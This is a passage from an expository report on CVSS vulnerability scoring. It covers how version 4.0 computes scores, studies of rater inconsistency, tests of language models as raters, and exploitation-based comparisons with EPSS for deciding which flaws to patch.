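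The experts may well share the formula's biases, and a test that compares their opinions with its scores could not detect this. They belonged to the group that had designed the formula and taught others to use it, and years of seeing 9.8 beside one kind of flaw and 6.1 beside another could shape anyone's opinion, whatever the instructions say. If the whole group underrated leaks of secret data, the formula would underrate them too, and the two would match just as closely. Testing whether the experts are right would require evidence from outside the group, such as the cost of real breaches or rankings by people who run hospitals and power plants.

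The experts' judgements were also less consistent than the pooled ranking suggests. On average, two experts put a pair of vectors in opposite orders 14.4% of the time. One expert, who had finished in 43 minutes, offered to repeat the exercise and reversed the order of 13.3% of the pairs. The spacing of the adjusted scores comes largely from the official ones, so the test provides little evidence for the distances between scores. The objection to arithmetic on ordinal scales applies most to those distances.

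### How version 4.0 builds a score

Mell and colleagues wrote that CVSS didn't use a table of expert judgements because experts could never rate every vector by hand. Version 4.0 does use a table, but experts ranked groups of vectors instead of rating each one.

Version 4 has eleven base metrics instead of eight. FIRST dropped Scope, and raters now assess loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other affected system. A new metric, Attack Requirements, covers conditions on the target that an attack depends on, such as a race between two processes. Attack Complexity now covers only defences that the attacker has to defeat. Version 3.1 lowered the score equally for both kinds of obstacle, although defeating a defence can be much harder. User Interaction now has three possible values, so visiting an infected page (Passive) is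 rated differently from clicking through a security warning (Active).

These questions, together with the threat and environmental metrics, allow about 15 million vectors. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes how the working group turned these vectors into scores.

1. **Grouping.** The group sorted the vectors into 270 sets. As CERT/CC explains, each vector gets a level on six summary questions, and the six levels together form its MacroVector, the label for its set. One summary question combines Attack Vector, Privileges Required and User Interaction. Another asks about losses on the vulnerable system, and has three levels: High losses of both confidentiality and integrity, some other High loss, or no High loss.

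2. **Comparison.** Experts looked at vectors that represented different sets and chose the more severe one.

3. **Ranking.** The group treated each choice as a chess match between two sets and applied Elo, the method that ranks chess players from their wins and losses. A gap in Elo points predicts how often an expert would call the higher set more severe. With the usual chess settings, 100 points means 64% of the time.

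4. **Drawing the boundaries.** Members marked where Critical, High, Medium and Low should begin in the ranking, so that the names would keep roughly their old meaning. Five members of a group of more than thirty took part, and FIRST averaged their answers.

5. **Assigning scores.** Within each severity band, a clustering method gave the same score to sets with similar Elo points, until the sets fitted the available values. The Critical band, for example, has eleven, from 9.0 to 10.0.

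6. **Interpolation.** A small deduction separates the milder vectors in a set from the worst ones.

The remote leak that scored 7.5 in version 3.1 shows how the last step works. The attack is easy and causes a High loss of confidentiality and nothing else. FIRST's table gives its set a score of 8.8, which applies to the worst vectors in the set, such as one with High losses of confidentiality and availability and a Low loss of integrity. The leak is three steps milder, because integrity drops one step, from Low to None, and availability drops two, from High to None. A vector in the set can drop at most eight steps on these questions, and the next set down scores 8.0, which is 0.8 lower, so the deduction on this count is 3/8 × 0.8 = 0.3. FIRST averages this with the deductions for the three other ways in which the flaw could fall to a lower set. Those are all zero here, so the average is 0.3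 ÷ 4 = 0.075. The score is 8.8 − 0.075 = 8.725, which rounds to 8.7.

A remote crash is also three steps milder than the worst vector in the same set, so it scores 8.7 as well.

### What the labels mean

A bare "8.7" could include the threat and environmental metrics or ignore them. Version 4.0 therefore asks publishers to label each score:

| Label | What the score takes into account |
|---|---|
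| CVSS-B | Base metrics only |
| CVSS-BT | Base and threat metrics |
| CVSS-BE | Base and environmental metrics |
| CVSS-BTE | All three |

A CVSS-B score assumes that attackers are already exploiting the flaw, because the calculation uses the worst case when the user leaves the threat metrics blank. FIRST also dropped two of the three old threat metrics and strengthened the one that remained, Exploit Maturity. If nobody has reported an attack or published exploit code, the leak's score drops from 8.7 to 6.6 in version 4.0. In version 3.1, the corresponding adjustment lowered it only from 7.5 to 6.9. Orange Cyberdefense, a security company, also finds a much larger gap between base and threat scores in version 4.0.

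### Does version 4.0 answer the critics?

FIRST has largely answered the complaint that it hides how it makes the scores. The guide explains each step, and the ranking comes from comparisons by experts, who never had to assign a number such as 0.22 to a Low loss. Comparisons suit ordered categories better than multiplication does.

However, some choices remain unexplained. The working group wrote the rules that define the 270 sets, and those rules determined which flaws the experts could tell apart. Orange Cyberdefense puts the number of expert responses in the thousands, but 270 sets form 36,315 pairs, so the experts may never have compared many of the pairs directly. The decimals don't have a clear meaning. A gap in Elo points reflects how often experts would agree on which set is worse, not how much worse it is, and the group then rescaled these gaps separately in each band. Mell and colleagues'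 test covers only version 3, so it doesn't validate the new table. OWASP's AIVSS, a score for AI agents that builds on version 4.0, inherits these choices.

The bunching of scores may not have improved. FIRST argues that counting possible vectors is the wrong way to judge it, since most of the 15 million will never describe a real flaw, and that the right way is to see how often vectors recur in actual CVEs. The January 2021 counts for version 3.1 allow a rough check. Suppose those flaws needed no special attack requirements and did no damage to other systems. Then five of the common vectors would score 8.7 in version 4.0:

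| Remote or nearby flaw | Score in version 3.1 | CVEs in January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash only | 7.5 | 3,834 |
| Leak only | 7.5 | 3,228 |
| Full control, but the attacker needs an ordinary account | 8.8 | 2,847 |
| Tampering only | 7.5 | 1,626 |
| Full control from the same local network | 8.8 | 440 |

Together they account for 11,975 CVEs, or 16.3% of the total, a larger share than the 13.6% that scored 9.8 in version 3.1. The true figure could be smaller, because raters would surely find special requirements or wider damage in some of these flaws. It could also be larger, because the table leaves out flaws that give full control once a victim passively takes part in the attack, which also score 8.7.

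Interpolation in version 4 doesn't always give different flaws different scores. FIRST wanted any change of answer to move the score by at least 0.1, but an easy remote attack on one system scores 6.9 whether it causes one Low loss or three. Version 3.1 scored these two flaws 5.3 and 7.3. They tie in version 4 because there is no lower set for losses on that system to interpolate towards.

Rescoring the same flaws gives little reason to think that version 4.0 lowers base scores overall. Kaspersky's *All about CVSS* reports that when people do this, scores between 4.0 and 9.0 tend to rise slightly, while critical ones often stay the same or fall. VulnCheck found a noticeably smaller share of High and Critical ratings among CVEs scored with version 4.0 than with earlier versions. Both findings can be true, but rescoring is the better comparison because VulnCheck's groups contain different flaws.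 VulnCheck's result also depends heavily on the habits of one database, VulDB, which published so many of the version 4.0 scores. For instance, a publisher that often rated the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability all Low would report fewer Highs under version 4.0, because what was a 7.3 is now a 6.9, which is Medium.

The changes remove some sources of disagreement between raters and add others. Raters no longer have to decide what counts as a security authority, and the guide settles several cases that used to be ambiguous. However, raters now have three more questions to answer and new distinctions to draw, such as the one between Passive and Active. Only experiments with raters can show which effect is larger.

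The labels help readers who know what the "B" stands for avoid mistaking a base score for a measure of risk. FIRST says that a CVSS-BTE score comes much closer to risk, provided that the organisation has automated filling in the extra metrics. Dave Dugal, a co-chair of the working group, told README that a company can assess its own environment once and apply the result to every CVE. Mayuresh Dani of the security company Qualys doubted that companies would do this without extra staff. If he is right, companies without those staff would keep using the supplier's score, which is riskier under version 4.0 because that score assumes an attack is already under way. A company that fixes every vulnerability scored 7.0 or above and never fills in the threat metric would treat the leak as an 8.7, even if nobody had ever tried to exploit it.

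## Experiments on whether raters agree

FIRST says that a CVSS score should not depend on who does the scoring. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues tested this in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), using an online survey of 196 people who regularly rate vulnerabilities with CVSS. Participants had an average of 6.5 years' experience with CVSS, and about half called themselves advanced or expert. Each participant read short descriptions of four vulnerabilities and filled in a version 3.1 vector for each.

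### Where 196 raters split

The researchers divided eight flaws between two groups of raters. Six were common kinds of vulnerability. The other two were cases where a precaution was missing, which does no harm by itself but makes other attacks easier. The researchers concentrated on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope because experienced raters had said these metrics regularly caused arguments, and because they depend less than the other metrics on how a customer has set up the software. The results therefore don't give an average rate of disagreement across all eight CVSS metrics.

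The table shows how raters split on one metric for each of the six vulnerabilities. The last column gives the score each answer produces when the other metrics keep the values that FIRST or the NVD published.

| Flaw | Disputed metric | Raters' answers | Resulting scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious PDF opened in Google Chrome | Attack Vector | About 70% Network, 30% Local | 8.8 (High) or 7.8 (High) |
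| Malicious PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat | Attack Vector | About 60% Local, 40% Network | 7.8 (High) or 8.8 (High) |
| Banking app that accepts a fake server | Attack Vector | About 60% Network, nearly 30% Adjacent | 7.4 (High) or 6.8 (Medium) |
| Cross-site scripting through a crafted link | User Interaction | 76% Required, 24% None | 6.1 (Medium) or 7.2 (High) |
| Cross-site scripting stored on the website | User Interaction | 58% Required, 42% None | 5.4 (Medium) or 6.4 (Medium) |
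| Database attack by someone with an administrator's login | Scope | About 60% Unchanged, 40% Changed | 7.2 (High) or 9.1 (Critical) |

FIRST has a rule for most of these cases, but many raters didn't follow it. In stored cross-site scripting, for example, the hostile code runs for anyone who visits the page. FIRST counts the visit as user interaction, but 42% of raters didn't, reasoning that the victim was only browsing.

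Raters did worse on Scope, splitting roughly 60 to 40 in favour of Unchanged on all five flaws for which the researchers examined it. FIRST's rules make Changed the right answer for the two cross-site scripting flaws and Unchanged the right answer for the other three, so the raters' answers had almost nothing to do with the flaw. One participant compared asking 10 people for their opinion to getting 10 coin tosses.

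The database attack shows how much a single answer can matter. The attacker needs an administrator's login and can then read, alter and delete data. With Scope Unchanged:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.27 × 0.85 = 1.23

Base score = Roundup(5.87 + 1.23) = 7.2

If the rater chooses Changed, the constant for High privileges rises from 0.27 to 0.50, Impact rises to 6.05, and the formula multiplies the sum by 1.08:

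Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.50 × 0.85 = 2.29

Base score = Roundup(1.08 × (6.05 + 2.29)) = 9.1

The flaw's rating rises from High to Critical, mostly because the administrator login requirement now counts for less. The two raters may agree about that requirement and still give scores 1.9 points apart.

Wunder and colleagues measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is near 0 when answers look random and 1 when everyone agrees. It was 0.02 for User Interaction in stored cross-site scripting and below 0.1 for Scope on every flaw. For Attack Vector in the banking app it was a fairly high 0.75, although raters were about as divided there as on the PDF flaws. The coefficient spaces categories evenly, so a split between Network and Adjacent counts as a small disagreement. In the CVSS formula, the step from Network to Adjacent (0.85 to 0.62) is much bigger than the step from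 Adjacent to Local (0.62 to 0.55).

Neither years of using CVSS nor self-rated knowledge of FIRST's documents predicted correct answers, but participants who consulted the documents while rating did better. About 30% of participants had never read them. Participants who had taken FIRST's training course did no better than the rest, but only 11 had taken the version 3.1 course, too few to say much about its effect.

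Raters had a different problem with the two missing precautions, a web server that reveals its version number and a cookie without a protective setting. FIRST's rule is that a flaw with no impact scores zero, but fewer than 10% of raters gave either of them a zero. One rater admitted to arbitrarily choosing a Physical attack vector to force the score down to Low. Working backwards from a score like this produces a plausible score with a vector that misdescribes the flaw.

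### The same raters nine months later

In autumn 2021, 59 of the participants rated four flaws, two of which they had rated before. Of these 59 people, 68% put at least one of the repeated flaws in a different severity band than they had the first time. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) changed band. Of those, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the raters had not simply become stricter or more lenient.

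The researchers deliberately repeated the less consistently rated flaw from each pair of similar ones, so raters may change their minds less often on typical flaws. Raters changed their minds about as often on the two real vulnerabilities (25 of 59 ratings) as on the missing precautions (26 of 59), so the missing precautions don't explain the result. If people often disagree with their own earlier ratings, hiring raters with similar backgrounds won't make the ratings consistent.

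Wunder and colleagues report that 85% of the evaluators found CVSS inconsistent and 80% found it useful. The first figure probably reflects the overwhelming majority who agreed that scores differ depending on who calculates them. Only about half agreed that CVSS is too inconsistent. The second figure excludes anyone who had stopped using CVSS, because only current users could take the survey.

### Vendors and the National Vulnerability Database

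Each participant in the survey rated alone, from a paragraph of text, but 55% said that colleagues always or often review their scores at work. Review might remove many of these differences before a score is published, but published scores disagree too. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared the NVD's version 3.1 scores with those from the organisations that issue CVEs, which include vendors, open-source projects and security researchers. Of the 43,997 CVEs that both had scored, 26,931 (61%) had conflicting scores.

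Zhang and colleagues' regression suggests that when vendors disagree with the NVD, their scores are typically about 0.3 points lower. This figure combines the regression's baseline, which is 1.5 points below the NVD, with a coefficient of +1.2 for vendors. Zhang and colleagues write that vendors' scores tend to be 1.2 points higher than the NVD's, but the coefficient compares vendors with other kinds of scorer. The same calculation puts security researchers' scores roughly 2 to 2.5 points below the NVD's. These are averages of differences in both directions, so an individual vendor's score can differ from the NVD's by much more than 0.3 points.

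Some organisations differ from the NVD much more on some questions than others. Wordfence, which specialises in WordPress security, disagreed with the NVD about User Interaction on 957 of 2,132 CVEs, more than three times as often as about any other question. Intel disagreed about Attack Complexity on 271 of 540 CVEs and about User Interaction on 210, but about Attack Vector on only one. Careless raters would probably spread their errors more evenly, so these organisations may consistently interpret some questions differently from the NVD. VulDB typically differed from the NVD on three of the eight questions.

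After January 2025, the share of organisations that typically differed from the NVD on at least one answer fell from 48% to 16%. However, both figures count a CVE as agreed whenever the NVD didn't score it, and the NVD was scoring a shrinking share of CVEs. Some of the improvement may be real, since very short CVE descriptions also became rarer, but the comparison can't show how much.

### Language models as raters

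With fewer CVEs getting a score from the NVD, automated rating has an obvious appeal. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score*, gave six language models the descriptions of more than 31,000 CVEs and compared their answers with the published vectors. GPT-5 did best overall:

| Metric | GPT-5 matches the published answer | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
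| User Interaction | 89% | 63% |
| Attack Vector | 88% | 73% |
| Attack Complexity | 85% | 84% |
| Integrity | 78% | 37% |
| Scope | 77% | 68% |
| Confidentiality | 76% | 45% |
| Privileges Required | 72% | 50% |
| Availability | 68% | 40% |

A vector is correct only if all eight answers are correct, so the share of fully correct vectors is lower than these percentages. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 would get about 15% of vectors entirely right. The true share is presumably higher, since errors tend to fall on the same CVEs. On Availability, all six models were wrong about the same 28.7% of CVEs. Combining the models raised average accuracy by only one percentage point, so Jafarikhah and colleagues concluded that the descriptions lack the necessary information.

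Longer reports may mislead raters because the people who write them can gain from overstating severity. Bug bounty programmes pay outside researchers to report flaws, usually paying more for severe ones. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight language models on 240 full reports from Huntr, a bounty platform for AI software, treating the CVSS vector that vendor and researcher had agreed on as the correct answer. The best model and prompt put 49.6% of reports in the right severity band, compared with 39.2% for rating every report Medium. Even the most accurate set-up missed the agreed score by about 1.6 points on average.

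The models usually erred by scoring reports too high. Every combination of model and prompt overrated at least 45% of the reports, and the worst overrated 91%. When the prompt included an example report, no model identified more than one of the 25 Low reports as Low. A rater needs only one plausible attack to justify a high score, but to give a low score they must conclude that nothing worse is possible, and people who submit bounty reports have little reason to show that.

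Feng and colleagues examined individual metrics for only a few reports, so they can't say how common each kind of error is. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files and so plant a login key. The agreed vector has no loss of confidentiality, because the flaw itself reveals nothing, but every model that gave a usable rating rated the loss High. The models also treated severe damage as a change of Scope. In an example from FIRST's specification, a flaw in Microsoft Word exposes all the system files on a computer but leaves Scope Unchanged, and all eight models rated it Changed. When a report left out a detail, such as who can call a vulnerable function, the models tended to rate it as the worst case.

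The eight models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1, all well behind the best available in October 2026, so current models may be more accurate. A small trial with Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that the effect of the narrative persists. One report said that a website let users change an account's email address without a password. The model reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the report never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. The researchers then had a model rewrite the report to separate the observed effect from the reporter's claims, and the score fell to 4.2. An earlier rewrite, which stated that the reporter had not claimed a takeover, had lowered it to 2.4. The trial covered just four reports, but the 1.8-point difference between two rewrites of the same facts is a reason for caution about having language models rate attacks on AI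 systems or AI incidents.

Arithmetic errors are the easiest of these problems to fix, because software can compute the score from the model's vector. This matters for weaker models, such as the untuned model in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), whose written score matched the score computed from its own vector for only 3.4% of CVEs. But the written scores were closer to the published ones, with an average error of 1.6 points, compared with 2.1 for the computed scores.

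### Vague rules, missing facts and jumps in the formula

If two raters would still disagree after learning everything about a flaw, the cause is a vague rule rather than a missing fact. Raters would still disagree about stored cross-site scripting, because they dispute whether visiting a page counts as interaction. Most disagreements about Scope are also of this kind. Clearer definitions could settle these cases if raters read them. Replacing the score with a recommended action, as the SSVC decision tree does, wouldn't settle them, because someone still has to answer the tree's questions.

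Missing facts matter more for the metrics that Wunder and colleagues left aside. In their survey, raters complained about missing context 67 times for the three losses, but only three times for User Interaction. Zhang and colleagues found 159 groups of Microsoft CVEs with the same text, weakness type and product, and Microsoft had given different vectors within 75 of these groups. Microsoft may well have had good reasons for the differences, but an outsider with only the text can't reproduce them.

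Two raters who know the facts and follow the rules can still differ because they are rating different things. For example, a Linux distributor that turns on an extra security feature by default may correctly score a flaw lower than the original program's developers do.

The formula determines how much these disagreements matter, though it doesn't cause them. Raters' scores for the Acrobat flaw were a full point apart, but both were High. For the banking app the gap was only 0.6, but it straddled the boundary at 7.0, so a company that fixes every High would fix the flaw or leave it depending on who rated it. Better definitions would make such cases rarer, while wider gaps between bands or a published range of scores would reduce their effect. All of these studies used version 3 scores, so they can't show whether dropping Scope in version 4.0 has helped.

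### Agreement is not accuracy

Raters who agree may all be wrong. For CVE-2019-5736, a flaw in runC, a tool for running software in containers, the NVD, Red Hat and Canonical all answered that the attacker needs no privileges. Two analysts who had carried out the attack told Zhang and colleagues that it requires full administrator's rights inside the container, and they rated the privileges required as High. Their vector still gives the same score as Red Hat's, 7.7, because Red Hat rated the attack as complex and they did not. Comparing only the scores would miss both disagreements.

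None of these studies measured whether scores reflect how much harm a flaw can do. Wunder and colleagues took their correct answers from FIRST's examples, so they measured whether raters follow FIRST's conventions. Jafarikhah and colleagues used published vectors, which depend heavily on who published them. In the bounty study, a vendor and a researcher negotiated the vectors, and the researcher's reward could depend on the result.

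The choice of reference score can reverse a finding. For the report about changing an email address, Huntr's published score is 8.1 and the NVD's is 3.5. Rewriting the report moved the model's score from 6.1 to 4.2, closer to the NVD's and further from Huntr's. Whether this made the model more accurate depends on which reference score is right. Huntr's is based on an assumed takeover that the reporter never claimed.

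## Exploitation records and the difference between severity and risk

Records of real attacks allow a test of CVSS that doesn't depend on raters' opinions. They show which flaws attackers use, but not how much damage the attacks do. A company that fixes every flaw above some cut-off score needs those flaws to include most of the ones attackers will use, and not too many others. This doesn't require a linear relationship between scores and working attacks, which Howland looked at and did not find.

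### A case-control study of software flaws

*Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) uses a method from the 1950s research that linked smoking to lung cancer. That research compared cancer patients with similar people without the disease and looked at how many in each group had smoked. Allodi and Massacci treated flaws that attackers had exploited as the patients, and a high CVSS score as the smoking. They concluded that fixing flaws by CVSS score alone does little better than fixing them at random.

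*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013), an earlier version of the study, shows where that conclusion comes from, though its figures differ somewhat from the later ones. Allodi and Massacci took 49,599 flaws from the NVD, 8,122 with published demonstration attack code, and 114 from exploit kits, which are packages of attack tools sold on the black market. To find out which flaws attackers had used, they searched the security company Symantec's public records of viruses and network attacks, which listed 1,277 flaws.

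Allodi and Massacci used CVSS version 2 scores and treated a score of 6 or above as a warning. Of the exploited flaws, 79% scored that high, but so did 56% of all flaws in the NVD.

Exploited flaws differ from the rest in other ways too, so Allodi and Massacci also drew samples from the NVD that matched the exploited flaws' mix of losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. They repeated the draw 400 times. These are the median counts:

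| CVSS score | Exploited | Not exploited | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or above | 48 | 912 | 5.0% |
| Below 6 | 4 | 285 | 1.4% |

Allodi and Massacci emphasise the small difference between the two percentages, about 3.5 points, and contrast it with the 43% reduction in the risk of death from wearing a seat belt. Expressed as a ratio, the result looks much better for CVSS, because high-scoring flaws were 3.6 times as likely to be exploited. Someone with a repair budget needs to know how the rule of fixing everything scored 6 or above compares with fixing the same number of flaws at random. In this sample, the rule means fixing 77% of the flaws and catching 92% of the exploited ones, while a random 77% would catch 77% on average. About 5.0% of the repairs would go to exploited flaws under the rule, compared with 4.2% at random, so "little better than random" is a fair description.

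However, matching flaws on the losses they cause somewhat understates the usefulness of CVSS, because those losses do seem to matter to attackers. Of the exploited flaws, 52% caused a Complete loss of both confidentiality and integrity, compared with 20% of flaws in the NVD. The exploitability half of the score did very little to distinguish exploited flaws from the rest, because almost every flaw, exploited or not, scored between 8 and 10 out of 10 on it.

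A flaw's inclusion in a black-market exploit kit was a far better sign of attacks than its CVSS score. Symantec had recorded attacks on about 76% of the flaws in exploit kits, compared with 4% of those with only published demonstration code and 2% of those with neither. But the kits covered very few flaws. Symantec's records also mostly reflect mass attacks, so the study can't show which flaws a skilled attacker would use against a specific company.

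### What a cut-off of 7 costs and catches

Later studies measure patching rules by their coverage and efficiency. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, define the two as follows:

Coverage = exploited flaws that the rule flags ÷ all exploited flaws

Efficiency = exploited flaws that the rule flags ÷ all flaws that the rule flags

A rule that flags every flaw has perfect coverage but very poor efficiency. Picking flaws at random gives coverage equal to the share picked, so it is a useful baseline.

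Many organisations fix everything that scores 7 or above. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* gives figures from 2025 for this rule, based on about 239,000 CVEs and the attacks recorded over the following 30 days. The rule flags 50.7% of the CVEs, with a coverage of 74.6% and an efficiency of about 6%. In rough numbers, that means:

Flagged: 0.507 × 239,000 = 121,000

Flagged and exploited: 0.06 × 121,000 = 7,300

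All exploited: 7,300 ÷ 0.746 = 9,700

The rule therefore flags about 17 CVEs for every one that attackers exploit during the month, and it misses about 2,400 others that they exploit. Flagging a random half of the CVEs would have an efficiency of about 4%.

Dividing coverage by the share of flaws flagged shows how far a rule beats chance, and the result here is 1.5. In Jacobs and colleagues' figures for December 2022, the same rule catches 82.1% of exploited flaws by flagging 58.1% of all CVEs, a ratio of 1.4. The ratio is also 1.4 in Allodi and Massacci's unmatched figures, for a cut-off of 6. The datasets, CVSS versions and attack detection methods all differ, so the similarity is partly luck, but CVSS seems to have had a small, real advantage over chance for a long time.

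The rule has respectable coverage, so a company that fixed every vulnerability scored 7 or above would be fairly well protected, but few companies can fix that many. Jacobs and colleagues cite research on hundreds of companies in which the median company fixed 15.5% of its open vulnerabilities per month, and a quarter fixed less than 6.6%. Because the rule flags half of all vulnerabilities, these companies need some other way to choose which of the flagged ones to fix.

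### How EPSS estimates the chance of an attack

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model that estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given CVE within the next 30 days. FIRST publishes new estimates every day. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) described a formula with 16 inputs that was simple enough to calculate in a spreadsheet. Later versions use machine learning.

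Jacobs and colleagues built EPSS version 3 from 6.4 million records of exploitation between July 2016 and December 2022. The records came from four security organisations with sensors on networks around the world. Each record gave a date and a CVE, and together they covered 12,243 CVEs, or 6.4% of those published. The model had 1,477 inputs for each CVE, such as the vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, mentions on Twitter and whether anyone had published attack code. The inputs also include the CVSS base metrics, so EPSS already uses any information they contain about attackers' choices.

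The model consists of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. Jacobs and colleagues trained it on data from November 2021 to October 2022, used it to estimate probabilities for 1 December 2022, and compared these with the attacks of the next 30 days. The estimates were well calibrated, meaning that attackers used about 10% of the flaws that the model rated as having a 10% chance of attack.

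Exploitation probabilities can be combined in ways that would make no sense with CVSS scores. If a server has three flaws, each with an independent 10% chance of exploitation, the chance that attackers use at least one of them is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%. This is the chance that the sensors would record an attack somewhere in the world, so the chance of an attack on this particular server is probably much lower.

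| Rule | Test period | Share of CVEs flagged | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 9.1 or above | December 2022 | About 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS version 3, same amount of work | December 2022 | About 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| CVSS 7 or above | 2025 | 50.7% | 74.6% | About 6% |
| EPSS version 4, same coverage | 2025 | 6% | About 75% | 47% |

The current version, EPSS 5, went live on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 0.633 on data from May 2026, compared with 0.514 for version 4, on a measure where a perfect ranking of flaws would score 1 and a random one about 0.025. The announcement doesn't include a new comparison with CVSS, so version 4's figures are still the best available for that comparison. Empirical Security builds the model and sells support for it, which is a good reason to want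 independent tests.

### An outside test on new flaws

In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) tested how well CVSS and EPSS identify CVEs that are later listed as exploited. They reconstructed the scores that each CVE had 30 days after the NVD published it, and used each method to select 5% of the CVEs. They then counted how many of these CISA added during the next 180 days to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which also sets repair deadlines for US federal agencies. They excluded flaws that were already in the catalog at the time of selection. The test used EPSS 4, the current version at the time.

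| CVEs published | Number each method could choose | Later KEV entries | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS | Expected from a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 0.6 |

CVSS did better than chance in both periods. EPSS clearly beat it in 2025, but the difference of one in 2026 is very weak evidence because there were only 11 later entries.

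The CVSS results also depend on how ties are broken. So many flaws tied at 9.8 that Martinuz and Ceravolo filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places for 2025 with a tie-breaking rule, which gave priority to flaws published earlier. Other ways of choosing among the tied flaws could have caught from 3 to 9 of the 40 in 2025, and from 1 to 5 of the 11 in 2026. A company with time for 1,919 repairs would face the same problem, because it couldn't use the score to choose between flaws rated 9.8. The clustering of scores therefore matters in practice, at least for organisations that can fix only a few percent of flaws.

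CVSS also depended heavily on scorers other than the NVD. When Martinuz and Ceravolo discarded those other scorers' scores, CVSS caught one of the later entries in 2025 and none in 2026.

CVE-2025-68613, which CISA listed in March 2026, shows how the two methods' results can change over time. A week after publication, it had a CVSS score of 9.9 from an outside scorer and an EPSS probability of 3.5%, and both methods selected it. By day 30, its EPSS probability had risen to 63.8%, but the CVSS method no longer selected it because the NVD had published its own vector, with a base score of 8.8. The base score fell because a different rater had assessed the flaw, not because of anything attackers had done.

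EPSS caught only 40% of the later entries in 2025 with a budget of 5%, far below the roughly 75% coverage that Empirical Security reports for a budget of 6%. This is probably partly because old flaws are easier to predict. Jacobs and colleagues recorded attacks on almost 8,000 CVEs in December 2022 alone, about two thirds of all the CVEs they had seen exploited in six and a half years. Attackers clearly reuse the same flaws, and a model can do well by recognising them. Martinuz and Ceravolo's test includes only new flaws and leaves out those that CISA had listed within the first month. It also measures EPSS against catalog entries over six months, although the model predicts recorded attacks over 30 days. Together, the two methods missed 21 of the 40 later entries in 2025.

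### What EPSS leaves out

EPSS depends on what its sensors can detect. They mostly detect known patterns of attack on computers that face the internet, so they are less likely to pick up attacks on factory equipment or medical devices, or attacks that need physical access. An attempt counts as exploitation even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw. Jacobs and colleagues can't distinguish criminals from researchers, though they believe researchers account for little of the activity.

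Records of exploitation can therefore differ widely. In December 2022, the KEV catalog contained only 5.9% of the flaws that the EPSS sensors detected being attacked, and only 53.2% of the flaws in the catalog showed any activity that month. The catalog lists flaws that have been exploited at any time, so an entry can be correct even if nobody attacked the flaw that month. But a method's measured efficiency still depends on which record the researchers use.

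EPSS also does not estimate the consequences of an attack or account for an organisation's own defences, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* points out. A flaw with a 2% EPSS probability in a hospital's drug pumps may well deserve attention before one with a 50% probability on an isolated test machine. To judge this, the hospital needs to know what each machine does and how bad the damage would be. CVSS is supposed to help answer the second question.

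Outsiders can't fully check EPSS because FIRST does not release the model's data or code. A CERT/CC analyst who belongs to FIRST's EPSS group complains that ordinary members have no formal oversight of the model's development and see no more than any visitor to the website. The analyst also warns that the companies could stop donating the data or start charging for it. Like the CVSS formula, the EPSS formula is unexplained, but people can check its predictions against later attacks.

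### Is the score at fault, or the people using it?

FIRST's answer to the exploitation data is that CVSS doesn't predict attacks. Its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states in a heading that the base score "Measures Severity, not Risk", and NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* page carries a similar warning. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes base scores as worst-case severity, so a score of 9.8 isn't wrong just because nobody attacks the flaw.

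This is logically correct, because the data are evidence against a rule for choosing which flaws to repair. In his doctoral thesis, Allodi points out that the rule assumes attackers are equally likely to exploit every flaw, an assumption FIRST never made. All the comparisons above used base scores, so they don't show how well CVSS would do if organisations adjusted the scores for threats and their own systems.

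But most organisations have only the base score. For that reason, Empirical Security's *EPSS*, a post comparing rules for choosing which vulnerabilities to fix, uses published base scores. It also observes that many practitioners expect CVSS to track exploitation, despite the warning in its documentation. That warning does little for people who see only "9.8 Critical" in a scanning tool.

Official bodies have also encouraged the practice that the warnings forbid. Allodi and Massacci quote a NIST protocol, which the US government required for certain security products, advising organisations to "use CVSS base scores to assist in prioritizing the remediation" of known flaws. The protocol specified that the order would reflect relative severity and did not call the score a measure of risk. But the exploitation data are evidence against repairing flaws in order of severity, and organisations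 that did so were following official advice. Merchants likewise have to meet the payment card industry's cut-off of 4.0, so it seems unfair to blame these organisations and merchants alone for misusing the scores.

The defence also leaves little evidence for CVSS beyond its maintainers' agreement with it. Records of attacks can't support a severity score if they aren't a valid test of it, and none of the studies of exploitation recorded how much damage the attacks did.

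### AI and the flaws of 2026

Software companies now expect AI to find flaws much faster than people did. Empirical Security presents EPSS 5 as a way to handle the resulting large number of flaws, and notes that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommended EPSS for this purpose. Empirical Security does not say how many flaws AI has found. In *Less panic patching, more precision*, Cisco Talos also expects a great deal of patching, and warns that sorting the queue only by CVSS would use limited staff time on hypothetical attacks.

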